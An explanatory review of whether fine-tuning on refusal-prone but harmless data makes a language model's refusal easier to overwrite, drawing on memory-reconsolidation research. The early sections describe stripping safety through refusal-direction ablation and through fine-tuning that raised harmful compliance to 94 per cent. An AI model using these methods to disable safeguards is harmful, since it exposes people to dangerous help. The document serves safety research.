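# Does activating a model's safety behaviour during training make it easier to overwrite?

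## What it means to activate and to overwrite a safety behaviour

Developers usually train large language models to decline requests for help with harmful acts, a behaviour known as refusal. When a company trains a model further to adapt it to its own product, the extra training can weaken refusal even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Refusal might be easier to overwrite if the new data activate it during training than if it stays inactive. Memory researchers have proposed a similar effect in the brain, called reconsolidation, in which a retrieved memory becomes changeable for some hours.

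In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on different sets of 1,000 examples. One set held school mathematics problems with their solutions. Another held harmless requests worded in ways that inclined the model to refuse, each with an ordinary helpful answer. On a standard list of harmful requests, the copy trained on mathematics complied with 3 per cent, while the copy trained on the refusal-prone requests complied with 94 per cent.

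Mathematics problems differ from general requests in subject as well as in how much refusal they provoke, so these two results cannot support the argument on their own. A third copy, trained on general requests from the same collection in their original wording, gives a closer comparison. It complied with 4 per cent.

### Fine-tuning, gradients and adapters

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a target answer $y$. The procedure adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to make the targets more probable. In symbols, it minimises a loss

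$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target after reading the input. A target with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a target with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The gradient of $L$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and fine-tuning repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times.

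No term in this sum penalises a drop in refusals. If a change to the weights makes the targets more probable, training will make that change even if it also makes the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

Many experiments leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that researchers can attach and remove. A common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the model runs on $W + BA$, up to a scaling factor. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. $B$ starts at zero, so a fresh adapter has no effect until training begins. Wang and colleagues trained their models this way.

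The worry about harmless data goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass over Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model forgets its earlier safety training, or training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Neither explains why one harmless data set should do more damage than another.

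Later work has made the average harmless data set look less dangerous. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. Better learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps cut unsafe answers from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent. In the opening experiment, the copy that complied with only 4 per cent of harmful requests had trained on a cleaned version of the same Alpaca collection. The 94 per cent figure, which also came from harmless data, therefore needs a separate explanation.

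### The refusal direction

To tell whether a training example activates refusal, researchers need a way to detect refusal inside the model. As a model processes a request, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model discussed below and 5,120 in the largest. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept.

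Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the direction for refusal by subtraction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. They averaged each group and took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

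Each layer and token position has its own difference, and $r$ is the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, the product $\hat r \cdot x$ measures how strongly an activation $x$ points in the refusal direction.

They then changed that strength while the models were running. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. The pattern held in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Since adding the direction produces refusal and removing it takes refusal away, the direction is part of what causes refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang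 and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing a direction computed from English prompts increased compliance with harmful requests across the 14 languages tested.

Models nevertheless have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and every direction inside these cones controls refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though the effect weakened as dimensions were added, more so in small models. They also found refusal directions that are independent, in the sense that removing one doesn't change the strength of the other anywhere in the network.

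Model size may matter too. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppresses refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but is not enough in those with 8 billion weights or more. Yet the method had earlier worked at 72 billion weights. The difference may be that the newer models can reason at length before they answer.

Models also decline for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. With the safety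 direction removed, models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

In fine-tuning experiments, a strong reading along the refusal direction is good evidence that refusal is engaged, but a weak reading along one direction does not prove that the model's other refusal mechanisms are inactive. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) therefore measure how far refusal drifts against a fixed reference, a whole cone of directions taken from the model before fine-tuning.

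### Active, expressed, contradicted

"Activating refusal" can mean that the model's internal representation of refusal is active, so that its activations point strongly in the refusal direction. It can also mean that the model would refuse if left to respond on its own, or that the training target contradicts the refusal the model would have given. Pairing a request that the model refuses with a helpful answer usually meets all three conditions at once, which is why the meanings are easy to confuse.

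Models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, compares activations at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they group by whether the model is going to refuse. A harmless request that the model wrongly refuses is therefore grouped with harmless requests at the first place and with refused requests at the second.

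Zhao and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations along one of the two directions. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same shift makes a model refuse. So a model can refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless. *HARC* (2026) treats this separation as a weakness and trains models so that both directions become active together on harmful requests.

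The opposite case, in which the representation is active but the behaviour doesn't occur, appears in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes an internal refusal signal that holds steady through the reasoning, then drops sharply as the model begins its answer. An experimenter could therefore measure a strong refusal signal during the reasoning even though the output contains no refusal.

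Wang and colleagues measured mismatch in two ways. The simpler measure is the share of training requests that the model refuses before fine-tuning, which was only 34.2 per cent for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other is the probability that the model assigns to a fixed refusal sentence. For 99.7 per cent of the requests that the model did not openly refuse, this probability was higher than under the original wording, so most of the training set made refusal more likely without producing an open refusal.

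Mismatch depends on the target as well as the input. A request the model would refuse produces a large mismatch when the target is a helpful answer and hardly any when the target is a refusal. Mathematics examples also produce some mismatch, because the model would have worded the solution differently, but this mismatch is unrelated to whether the model answers or refuses.

### Four training conditions

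Crossing the state of refusal with the training target gives the conditions that the experiments on this question compare.

| Condition | Example | Refusal while the model trains | Mismatch over refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged and contradicted | A harmless request that the model refuses, with a helpful answer | On | Large |
| Engaged and confirmed | The same request, with a refusal | On | Small |
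| Dormant | A mathematics problem, with its solution | Idle | None |
| Engaged but overridden | A request that normally sets off refusal, with a helpful answer, while a temporary addition pushes the model to comply | Set off by the request, countered by the addition | Reduced for as long as the addition is there |

In the overridden condition, the experimenter adds an instruction to the prompt, a direction to the activations or an adapter to the model during training, then removes it when training ends. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that if a trait's direction is already present during fine-tuning, the model doesn't need to shift its own weights that way to fit the data. In *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, one adapter first learns the unwanted trait. It then stays attached and frozen while a second adapter learns the actual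 task, and the experimenter removes it before anyone uses the model. When the safety behaviour is refusal, the unwanted trait is readiness to comply with anything.

These conditions can separate explanations that a comparison of refused requests with mathematics cannot. If activity alone makes refusal fragile, as a literal reading of the memory analogy implies, training should damage refusal whenever the input activates it, even if the target confirms it. If mismatch causes the damage, refusal should survive when the target confirms it, and a temporary addition that removes the mismatch should protect the model. The overridden condition separates these explanations less cleanly than it seems to, because an addition that cancels the refusal direction suppresses the representation along with the mismatch, whereas an instruction in the prompt may leave the representation partly active.

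### Measuring what was lost

A model that stops refusing harmless training requests becomes more useful, and this alone does not make it less safe. In the larger model, fine-tuning cut refusals on the refusal-prone training requests from 34.2 to 1.9 per cent, which is what the targets trained it to do. Safety is lost when the change transfers, meaning that the model also refuses less often when it receives harmful requests that were not in the training data. "Overwritten" in this sense describes the model's behaviour, and the underlying representation may or may not have changed.

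Researchers usually measure transfer by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. This rate depends on what counts as complying. For the 94 per cent in the opening experiment, Wang and colleagues counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". They also had another model grade the same replies for harmfulness, from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), and the average was only 2.47. The model had largely stopped refusing, but many of its replies did not help fully. Arditi and colleagues score refusal phrases and harmful content separately.

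Test conditions can change the measured compliance rate as much as the choice of judge does. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6 per cent of one set of harmful requests when given its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and 79.9 per cent without it. Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 79.2 per cent with its system prompt and 74.8 per cent without. Studies also use different automatic judges and different test sets, such as the 330 requests used by Qi and colleagues and the 520 used by Wang and colleagues. A difference between two models in the same study is therefore much better evidence than a difference between percentages from two studies.

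An attack success rate of zero can mislead, because a model that refuses almost indiscriminately passes any test made up only of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tried the engaged and confirmed condition on the larger model by keeping the 1,000 refusal-prone requests and replacing the helpful answers with refusals. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the model also refused all 200 harmless requests it was given, up from 3.0 per cent before fine-tuning. After a second attempt, with more varied refusals as targets, it still refused 66.5 per cent of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues therefore count the condition as unresolved.

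## Reconsolidation experiments with drugs

The idea that activating a learned response makes it easier to change comes largely from experiments on fear in rats. In the usual experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives an electric shock to its feet. Later the tone alone makes it freeze, stopping every movement except breathing. Researchers use the time it spends frozen to measure how well it remembers.

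A memory is easy to disrupt for a few hours after learning, but then it withstands treatments that would have damaged it earlier. Neuroscientists call this change consolidation. According to the review *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation*, they have agreed for decades that it requires neurons to make new proteins. Much of the evidence comes from the amygdala, a brain structure essential for this kind of fear. Infusing the amygdala just after training with a drug that blocks protein synthesis leaves a rat with normal short-term memory but poor long-term memory. The same infusion a day later has no effect. According to the traditional theory, the memory is permanent by then.

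### Drugs given after a reminder

*Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* describes an exception that Misanin, Miller and Lewis reported in 1968. They taught rats to associate a noise with a shock to the feet, then passed an electric current through the rats' brains. The current disrupted the memory if it came immediately after training but not if it came 24 hours later. When they played the noise again just before the delayed current, though, the rats lost the memory.

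Nader, Schafe and LeDoux revived the idea in 2000 with a drug they could confine to one part of the brain. A day after teaching rats to fear a tone, they played the tone again without a shock, a reminder that researchers call reactivation. Immediately afterwards they infused anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the lateral nucleus of the amygdala. *Memory traces unbound* (Nader, 2003) describes a control group that received the same infusion a day after training but did not hear the tone again. Those rats stayed as afraid as before.

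*The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the reminded rats still showed fear four hours after the reminder and the drug, but that their fear had fallen sharply by 24 hours. When the experimenters waited six hours after the reminder before infusing the drug, the drug caused no amnesia.

These comparisons rule out some simple explanations. If the drug had only stopped rats from freezing, they would have frozen less at four hours. If it had damaged the amygdala, it would have reduced fear even without a reminder. Fear fell only when the rats received the drug soon after a reminder. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux proposed that retrieval had returned the memory to an unstable state (now called destabilisation), and that the memory needed new proteins to become stable again (reconsolidation).

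Debiec and colleagues found the same pattern in fear of a place. Their rats received eight shocks in a chamber and were put back in it for 90 seconds three days later. Rats given anisomycin in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, were still as afraid as before four hours after this reminder, but their fear had weakened a day after it. The drug had no effect on rats that got no reminder. In a second experiment, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus 45 days after training, when this memory no longer depends on it. The rats lost their fear only if they had just spent 90 seconds in the chamber. For about two days after such a reminder, the old memory depended on the hippocampus again.

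*The labile nature of consolidation theory* (2000), a commentary Nader, Schafe and LeDoux published the same year as their experiment, argued that consolidation happens again when a memory is activated. Taken literally, this means activation alone is enough to trigger reconsolidation. But the reminder in their experiment was a tone without the shock the rat had learned to expect, so it both activated the memory and contradicted it. Fine-tuning does the same when it pairs a request the model would normally refuse with a helpful answer.

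One way to separate activation from contradiction is to give the shock during the reminder as well. In *Reactivation of a consolidated auditory fear memory during a reinforced trial*, Duvarci, LeDoux and Nader gave rats one pairing of tone and shock on each of two days, so that the second pairing served as the reminder. The memory still became changeable. This doesn't clearly show that activation alone is enough, because after only one earlier pairing the rats were unlikely to be certain that a shock was coming.

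### Prediction error in human experiments

Experimenters can't infuse anisomycin into the brains of healthy volunteers, so Merel Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam used propranolol, a pill that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline and is believed to interfere indirectly with protein synthesis. On the first day, volunteers see one picture that is often followed by an unpleasant shock to the wrist and another that never is. On the second day, they see the feared picture again and take the drug. On the third day, they are tested with both pictures, while electrodes near the eye record how strongly they blink at a sudden loud noise. People blink harder when they are afraid, so the difference between the blinks during the two pictures measures the learned fear.

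Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet published the first of these experiments in 2009. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) write in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* that propranolol with a reminder removed the exaggerated blink, but the volunteers still knew which picture predicted a shock. Propranolol without a reminder had no such effect. In later laboratory experiments, the fear had not returned after a month, even when the volunteers received a few unannounced shocks, which usually bring it back.

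Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt then concluded that the reminder had to contain a prediction error, a difference between what the person expects and what happens. Whether a shock is surprising depends on the person's earlier training, so the same reminder can produce a prediction error in one person and not in another. The table gives the conditions of their 2013 and 2014 experiments, as described in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022). All the volunteers in the table took propranolol.

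| Year | Shocks during training | Reminder the next day | Prediction error | Fear on the third day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | After all three showings | One showing with a shock | None | Unchanged |
| 2013 | After one of three showings | One showing with a shock | Yes | Reduced |
| 2014 | After every second showing | One showing, no shock | None | Unchanged |
| 2014 | After every second showing | Two showings, no shock | One | Reduced |
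| 2014 | After every second showing | Four showings, no shock | Several | Unchanged |

The 2014 design relies on the volunteers learning the pattern of shocks. The first picture of a session had never brought a shock, so they weren't surprised when it came without one, but a second picture without a shock broke the pattern.

In the first row, a person who has always received a shock with the picture sees it again and receives another shock. The memory is active and the person is afraid, but nothing contradicts what they learned. This is the closest counterpart in the memory literature to training a model to refuse a request it would already refuse. Propranolol had no effect on the fear in this case, or when a single picture without a shock retrieved the fear but matched what the person expected. These results suggest that activating a memory is not enough to make it open to change, even when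 the person visibly expresses the learned response.

Four pictures without a shock had no effect either. Sevenster and colleagues concluded that too much new information also prevents destabilisation, perhaps because the brain starts to form a separate memory that the picture is now safe. This kind of learning is called extinction. But the four pictures did not extinguish the fear, so the volunteers seemed to be in an intermediate state, which researchers named limbo, with neither destabilisation nor extinction under way.

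If the table is right, the reminder works only within a narrow range, and that range depends on each person's training. A null result could therefore mean either that the experimenter missed the range or that the effect does not exist.

### Failed replications

Bos and colleagues ran pilot studies for a project on the limits of the basic effect, but the effect did not appear. Their 44 volunteers learned to fear one of two spider pictures, took 40 mg of propranolol the next day, and saw the feared picture once without a shock 90 minutes later. On the third day they still blinked harder at the feared picture than at the safe one. To make the missing shock more surprising, the experimenters told the last 20 volunteers that the shock would follow "in most cases" instead of "sometimes", as they had told the first 24, but this made no difference.

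All 44 volunteers took propranolol, so there was no placebo group to show how much fear they would have had without it. Bos and colleagues accept that the drug might have weakened the memory somewhat, but it clearly did not remove the fear, which it had done in the earlier experiments. The volunteers' systolic blood pressure fell from 120 to 107, which indicates that the drug had reached the body. Extinction failed as well. Even after a dozen pictures without a shock, the volunteers' blinks still differed between the feared picture and the safe one. This suggests that something more general than reconsolidation had gone wrong.

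A later experiment had a better control. In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, Schroyens, Beckers and Kindt (2017) taught each volunteer to fear two pictures, a spider and a gun, and used a cup as the safe picture. The reminder contained only one of the feared pictures, so each person's fear of the other showed what propranolol did without a reminder. Of the 39 people in the analysis, 20 saw the reminder against the same background as in training and 19 saw it against a new one. The researchers expected the drug to work only with the old background, but it didn't work with either. On the third day, the volunteers feared the picture from the reminder as much as the other one.

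Participants learned little during training, which weakens the study. At the end of the first day, the effect size for the difference between responses to feared and safe pictures was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.33 in similar earlier studies. It is hard to test whether a drug can remove a memory that weak, so Schroyens and colleagues looked separately at the 11 people who had learned well. They saw the same pattern, though 11 people are too few for a statistical test.

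They also disclosed pilot studies, with 51 people in all, in which propranolol had not worked either. They counted at least 11 successful studies from their laboratory against the failure reported by Bos and colleagues, and mentioned another failure from an independent group. The 11 successes are substantial evidence, but they are less convincing when unsuccessful pilots may go unpublished.

The most direct challenge to the prediction-error result came from the laboratory that had produced it. In a preregistered study, Stemerding and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment with 91 students in three groups of about 30, compared with about 20 per group in the original. The students learned that one of two coloured patterns was followed by a shock every second time it appeared. The next day they saw that pattern once, twice or four times without a shock, and all of them took 40 mg of propranolol.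 Based on the original result, only the students who saw it twice should have lost their fear.

The three groups did not differ on the first test of the third day. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by about ten to one. But none of the groups blinked harder at the feared pattern than at the safe one, including the two groups whose fear should have survived. Stemerding and colleagues attribute this to stronger blinks at the safe pattern, which the students had not seen since the first day. Over the whole session, all three groups responded more to the feared pattern. After three unannounced shocks, the difference in responses to the two patterns was clear in every group, and the Bayes factor again favoured no difference between groups, by about eleven to one.

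The experiment did not reproduce the effect, but its control groups did not behave as a clean test required. Fear did not extinguish normally, and there was no placebo group. Stemerding and colleagues also replaced the original experiment's pictures, a spider and a gun, with coloured patterns, because the pictures had not produced more fear than the safe picture in a pilot study. They told the students that the shock would come on every other showing, whereas the original instructions had said 50 per cent of showings.

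Experiments on rats don't depend on participants understanding instructions. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, by Luyten and colleagues (2021), describes seven experiments in which rats learned to fear a tone, heard it again and received a drug. Four used propranolol, two used rapamycin, and one compared anisomycin and cycloheximide, which both block protein synthesis. None produced evidence that the rats froze less when they later heard the tone without the drug. Each propranolol experiment had only five to eight rats per group, too few to detect a modest effect on its own, but the experiment with anisomycin and cycloheximide had 10 to 14.

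Luyten and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, whereas the 2000 experiment put anisomycin directly into the amygdala. Nader had already argued in 2003 that the route could matter because reconsolidation is faster than consolidation, so it may be over before a drug injected into the body has blocked enough protein synthesis in the brain. The findings of Luyten and colleagues therefore don't overturn the 2000 result. They cast more doubt on the studies they were trying to repeat, which injected the same drugs into the body and reported amnesia.

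### Whether the memory was destabilised

Researchers who believe in reconsolidation can attribute all these failures to reminders that did not destabilise the memory. A drug can block the return to stability only if the memory has first become unstable, so an experiment in which it stayed stable could not show whether reconsolidation exists. Stemerding and colleagues favour this explanation of their own result, since the volunteers' heart rate and blood pressure fell as expected after propranolol.

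The reply may be correct, but experimenters cannot observe destabilisation directly in a human volunteer, so they infer it from a loss of fear a day later. If they also take the absence of a loss to mean that the memory was not destabilised, no result can count against the theory. The same problem affects boundary conditions, the proposed limits on when reconsolidation occurs, such as the age or strength of a memory. *Fear not* (Milton, 2019) explains that researchers usually identify these limits from cases in which a drug failed to cause amnesia. A boundary condition found that way describes the failures but does not explain them unless it also predicts the outcome of a new experiment.

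The failures in humans can be explained in nearly opposite ways. Bos and colleagues suggested that their volunteers had not learned the link between picture and shock confidently enough to be surprised when the shock didn't come. Stemerding and colleagues suggested that the fear was too strong, or that the students had learned the rule so well that its violation led them to form a new memory instead of changing the old one. The evidence on surroundings could also support opposite explanations. Schroyens and colleagues cite studies in which a new setting prevented reconsolidation and others in which strong or old memories became changeable only in a new setting.

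A fair test needs a sign that the memory was destabilised, and that sign must not depend on the outcome. One candidate is a change in how strongly people expect a shock. In the successful 2014 experiment, volunteers' expectancy ratings fell after reminders that produced a prediction error and stayed level after the reminder that did not. In the 2022 repetition, the ratings did not fall in any group, which supports the view that the reminder did not surprise anyone.

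Stemerding and colleagues then divided the 31 students who had seen the pattern twice into 13 who expected the shock less than before and 18 who did not. If prediction error was what had been missing, the 13 should have lost their fear, but they responded like the others. This is the closest the human studies come to testing the reply, and the result goes against it. However, the groups are small, and the dividing line was arbitrary because nobody knows how far expectations must fall. The ratings also measure surprise, which the theory says is necessary for destabilisation but which may not be sufficient.

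In 2003, Nader proposed a different check, though it did not hold up as a general rule. Nader suggested that reconsolidation and extinction compete and that anisomycin blocks whichever is dominant. This can be tested, because the experimenter can see whether freezing declines during the reminder session. The proposal drew on two early studies in which anisomycin after a reminder left animals more afraid than untreated ones. Both had used reminder sessions long enough to cause extinction, whereas the studies that found amnesia had used sessions without extinction. However, LeDoux, Duvarci and Nader (2003), in *Intra-amygdala anisomycin blocks the reconsolidation of briefly reactivated or extinguished auditory fear*, gave rats a brief reminder of one tone and extinguished their fear of another before infusing the drug. Anisomycin blocked reconsolidation for the first tone and further reduced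 freezing to the second, whereas blocking extinction should have left the rats more afraid of it.

Destabilisation can also be checked biochemically in rats. It seems to need NMDA receptors, which help connections between neurons to change. When these receptors are blocked, anisomycin after a reminder no longer damages the memory. *Activity Dependent Protein Degradation Is Critical for the Formation and Stability* proposes that neurons first break down proteins at the connections that store the memory and then have to replace them. The experimenters gave rats a reminder followed by either anisomycin, a second drug that blocks protein breakdown, or both drugs, and concluded that the breakdown controls destabilisation. An experimenter could therefore confirm in some rats that a given reminder starts the breakdown, and test anisomycin in others. If anisomycin failed after a reminder that reliably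 starts the breakdown, it would be hard to argue that the memory was never destabilised.

The circularity weakens the defence of the theory more than it weakens the original evidence. Reminded and unreminded rats did differ in the 2000 experiment, and other laboratories later found the same difference with other drugs and in other species, including crabs and chicks. The evidence in humans is more doubtful. Stemerding and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for reconsolidation may be more complex than researchers believed, or that the earlier reductions in fear may have come from some other process.

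### Erasure or failed retrieval

Even when the drug works and the rat no longer freezes, the drug may have erased the fear memory, or it may have left the memory in place but made it harder to retrieve. Researchers can't tell which from the absence of freezing alone.

Experimenters usually test whether a memory has survived by trying to bring it back. They wait some weeks, give an unannounced shock, or test the animal in different ways. In Debiec's rats, the memory did not return with time or under several kinds of test. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* reports that anisomycin after a reminder also prevented fear from returning, either with time or after a fresh shock. After ordinary extinction, fear often returns in both situations, so these results suggest a change to the original memory.

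In other experiments the memory came back. Chicks given anisomycin after a reminder could show the memory again in later tests, and the experimenters concluded that it had been in the brain throughout. Lattal and Abel reported a similar recovery in mice in 2004. Mice given anisomycin after a reminder of a place they feared froze less the next day, but about three weeks later they froze as much as untreated mice. The deficit lasted in mice that were given the drug after the original training instead.

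If a memory returns without further training, the drug cannot have erased it, but a memory that fails to return may still be stored, because the experimenter may not have found the right way to retrieve it. Ryan and colleagues showed in 2015 how much the method of retrieval can matter. They labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a box, so that light could activate them, and then gave the mice anisomycin. The mice froze little when they went back into the box, but they froze in a different box when the experimenters shone light on the labelled neurons.

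The drug had also prevented the usual strengthening of connections onto those neurons. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the memory is stored in the pattern of which neurons connect to which, and that stronger connections allow an ordinary cue to retrieve it. In their main experiment they gave the drug straight after learning, so the result bears most directly on consolidation. The result also means that amnesia after anisomycin does not prove that the memory has gone, even when every ordinary cue fails.

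## Reconsolidation experiments with new learning

In some reconsolidation experiments, people or animals retrieve an old memory and then learn something that conflicts with it, without being given a drug. These experiments are a closer parallel to fine-tuning than those using anisomycin, because fine-tuning interferes with a model's old behaviour only by giving it new examples. If retrieval makes the old memory changeable, the new learning should alter it. Otherwise, the new learning should form a separate memory, and the old one may come back later.

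### Extinction after a reminder

Ordinary extinction seems to work in the second way, because the fear often returns with time (spontaneous recovery), after a few unannounced shocks (reinstatement), or in different surroundings (renewal).

In 2009 Monfils and colleagues reported a way to stop fear from returning. They taught rats to fear a tone, and the next day played it 19 times without a shock. Some rats heard all 19 tones in one run. Others heard one tone, waited 10 minutes, one hour, six hours or a day, and then heard the other 18. A month later, fear had returned in the rats that had no gap or had waited six hours or longer, but not in those that had waited 10 minutes or an hour. The LeDoux Lab's *2008 SfN Abstracts*, where the group first described the method, also report that fear did not return after new shocks or in new surroundings.

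Monfils and colleagues then paired the tone with a shock again. Rats that had waited an hour after the single tone learned the fear less readily than rats that had never heard the tone before. The first group seems to have kept some knowledge that the tone was safe, because the two groups should have learned equally well if the procedure had only erased the old memory.

All these rats heard the tone the same number of times, so only the timing differed. The experiment is well controlled, but it can show little about retrieval itself, because the first tone of an ordinary extinction session also reminds the rat of the shock. *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans* (Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues, 2020) points out that the new procedure is essentially extinction with a 10-minute break after the first trial. The training contradicted an active memory in both groups, so there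 was no dormant memory for comparison. Even a reliable result would show only that a pause after retrieval matters, not that retrieved memories are easier to overwrite than unretrieved ones.

Schiller and colleagues tried the method on people in 2010. Volunteers saw a blue square and a yellow square, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5 per cent of its showings. The next day, one group saw that square once without a shock, as a reminder, then waited 10 minutes before going through extinction. A second group waited six hours after the reminder, and a third had extinction with no reminder.

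Electrodes on the fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. To measure how much fear had returned by the third day, the researchers compared the difference between responses to the two squares on that day's first showing with the difference on the last showing of extinction. Fear returned in the volunteers who had waited six hours and in those who had no reminder, but not in those who had waited 10 minutes. Some of the volunteers came back a year later and received a few unannounced shocks, and again only the 10-minute group seemed to be protected.

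In a second experiment, each volunteer learned to fear two coloured squares and saw only one of them as a reminder before extinction. After new shocks, they responded less to the reminder square than to the other. Since each person served as their own comparison, differences between people in how easily they learn or sweat could not explain the result. Therapists already treat anxiety by repeatedly exposing patients to what they fear, so the two experiments suggested that a brief reminder beforehand might prevent relapse.

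### Replications and missing participants

Golkar, Bellander and colleagues repeated the second design in *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012), using photographs of frightened faces instead of squares. Nineteen people learned that two of three faces could be followed by a shock. The next day they saw one of those two faces once, waited 10 minutes and then underwent extinction training with all three. On the third day they received four unannounced shocks before seeing the faces again.

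Fear returned both to the face the volunteers had been reminded of and to the one they had not. Their startled blinks grew by a similar amount for each, and their skin conductance showed no effect of the reminder either. Leaving out six people who had not clearly learned or extinguished the fear did not change the result. The other experiment used stimuli with no natural link to fear, more like the coloured squares, and the reminder did not help there either.

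The first of these experiments had only 19 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, though Schiller and colleagues had based their own claim for this design on only 18. The shocks also made people blink harder at the safe face, so part of what returned was general jumpiness.

Chalkia and colleagues closely replicated the first experiment by Schiller and colleagues. They used the same coloured squares, the same rate of shocks and the same 10-minute gap, and left out only the six-hour group. Before data collection began, the journal *Cortex* reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the result regardless of the outcome.

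Schiller and colleagues had reported excluding 8 per cent of participants because they did not learn the fear on the first day or lose it on the second. When Chalkia and colleagues applied the published rules to their own first 35 participants, they found they would have to exclude about three quarters. They stopped testing and asked for the original data, which arrived five months later.

McIntosh and Chambers (2020), in *The three R's of scientific integrity*, an editorial in the same journal, write that the reported exclusions covered only people who had completed all three days. Schiller acknowledged that the team had dropped many more, around half of everyone enrolled, by making "a judgment call" once data from the first or second day were available. The original team later published an addendum with new criteria, but no set of rules fully matched their decisions. Under the addendum's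 criteria, three people they had included should have been excluded, and nine they had excluded should have been included.

Excluding people who never learned the fear is reasonable, because a fear that never formed can't return. But experimenters who decide case by case whom to exclude can unintentionally change the result. The risk is greater here because the fear measured at the last showing on the second day is also the baseline for how much returns on the third.

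Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) therefore reanalysed the original data using the exclusion rules from the first report, the rules from the addendum, no exclusions, and the exclusions the original team had actually made. Only the last analysis gave results at all consistent with the published conclusion. Even then, the groups did not differ significantly in how much fear returned after new shocks. For the experiment with two feared squares, Chalkia and colleagues could not reproduce the statistical result on which the claim depended.

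The replication used an approximation of the original team's decisions that matched 93 per cent of them. Chalkia and colleagues tested 246 people to obtain 124 who met the criteria, 62 with a reminder and 62 without. Each group was nearly three times as large as in the original experiment, which gave them a 90 per cent chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in earlier human experiments.

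Fear returned in both groups. The difference in skin conductance between the two squares grew by 0.21 units in people who had the reminder and by 0.16 in those who did not. This gap between the groups was small, not significant, and opposite to the theory's prediction. After four unannounced shocks, the increases were 0.22 with the reminder and 0.21 without it. A second way of processing the data also showed fear returning in both groups.

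This replication excluded half its participants too, so it doesn't show how a reminder affects people who learn poorly. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* provides some evidence about them, because it reports responses to reminded and unreminded stimuli first with no exclusions and then with the addendum's criteria. The reminder made no difference to the return of fear in either analysis.

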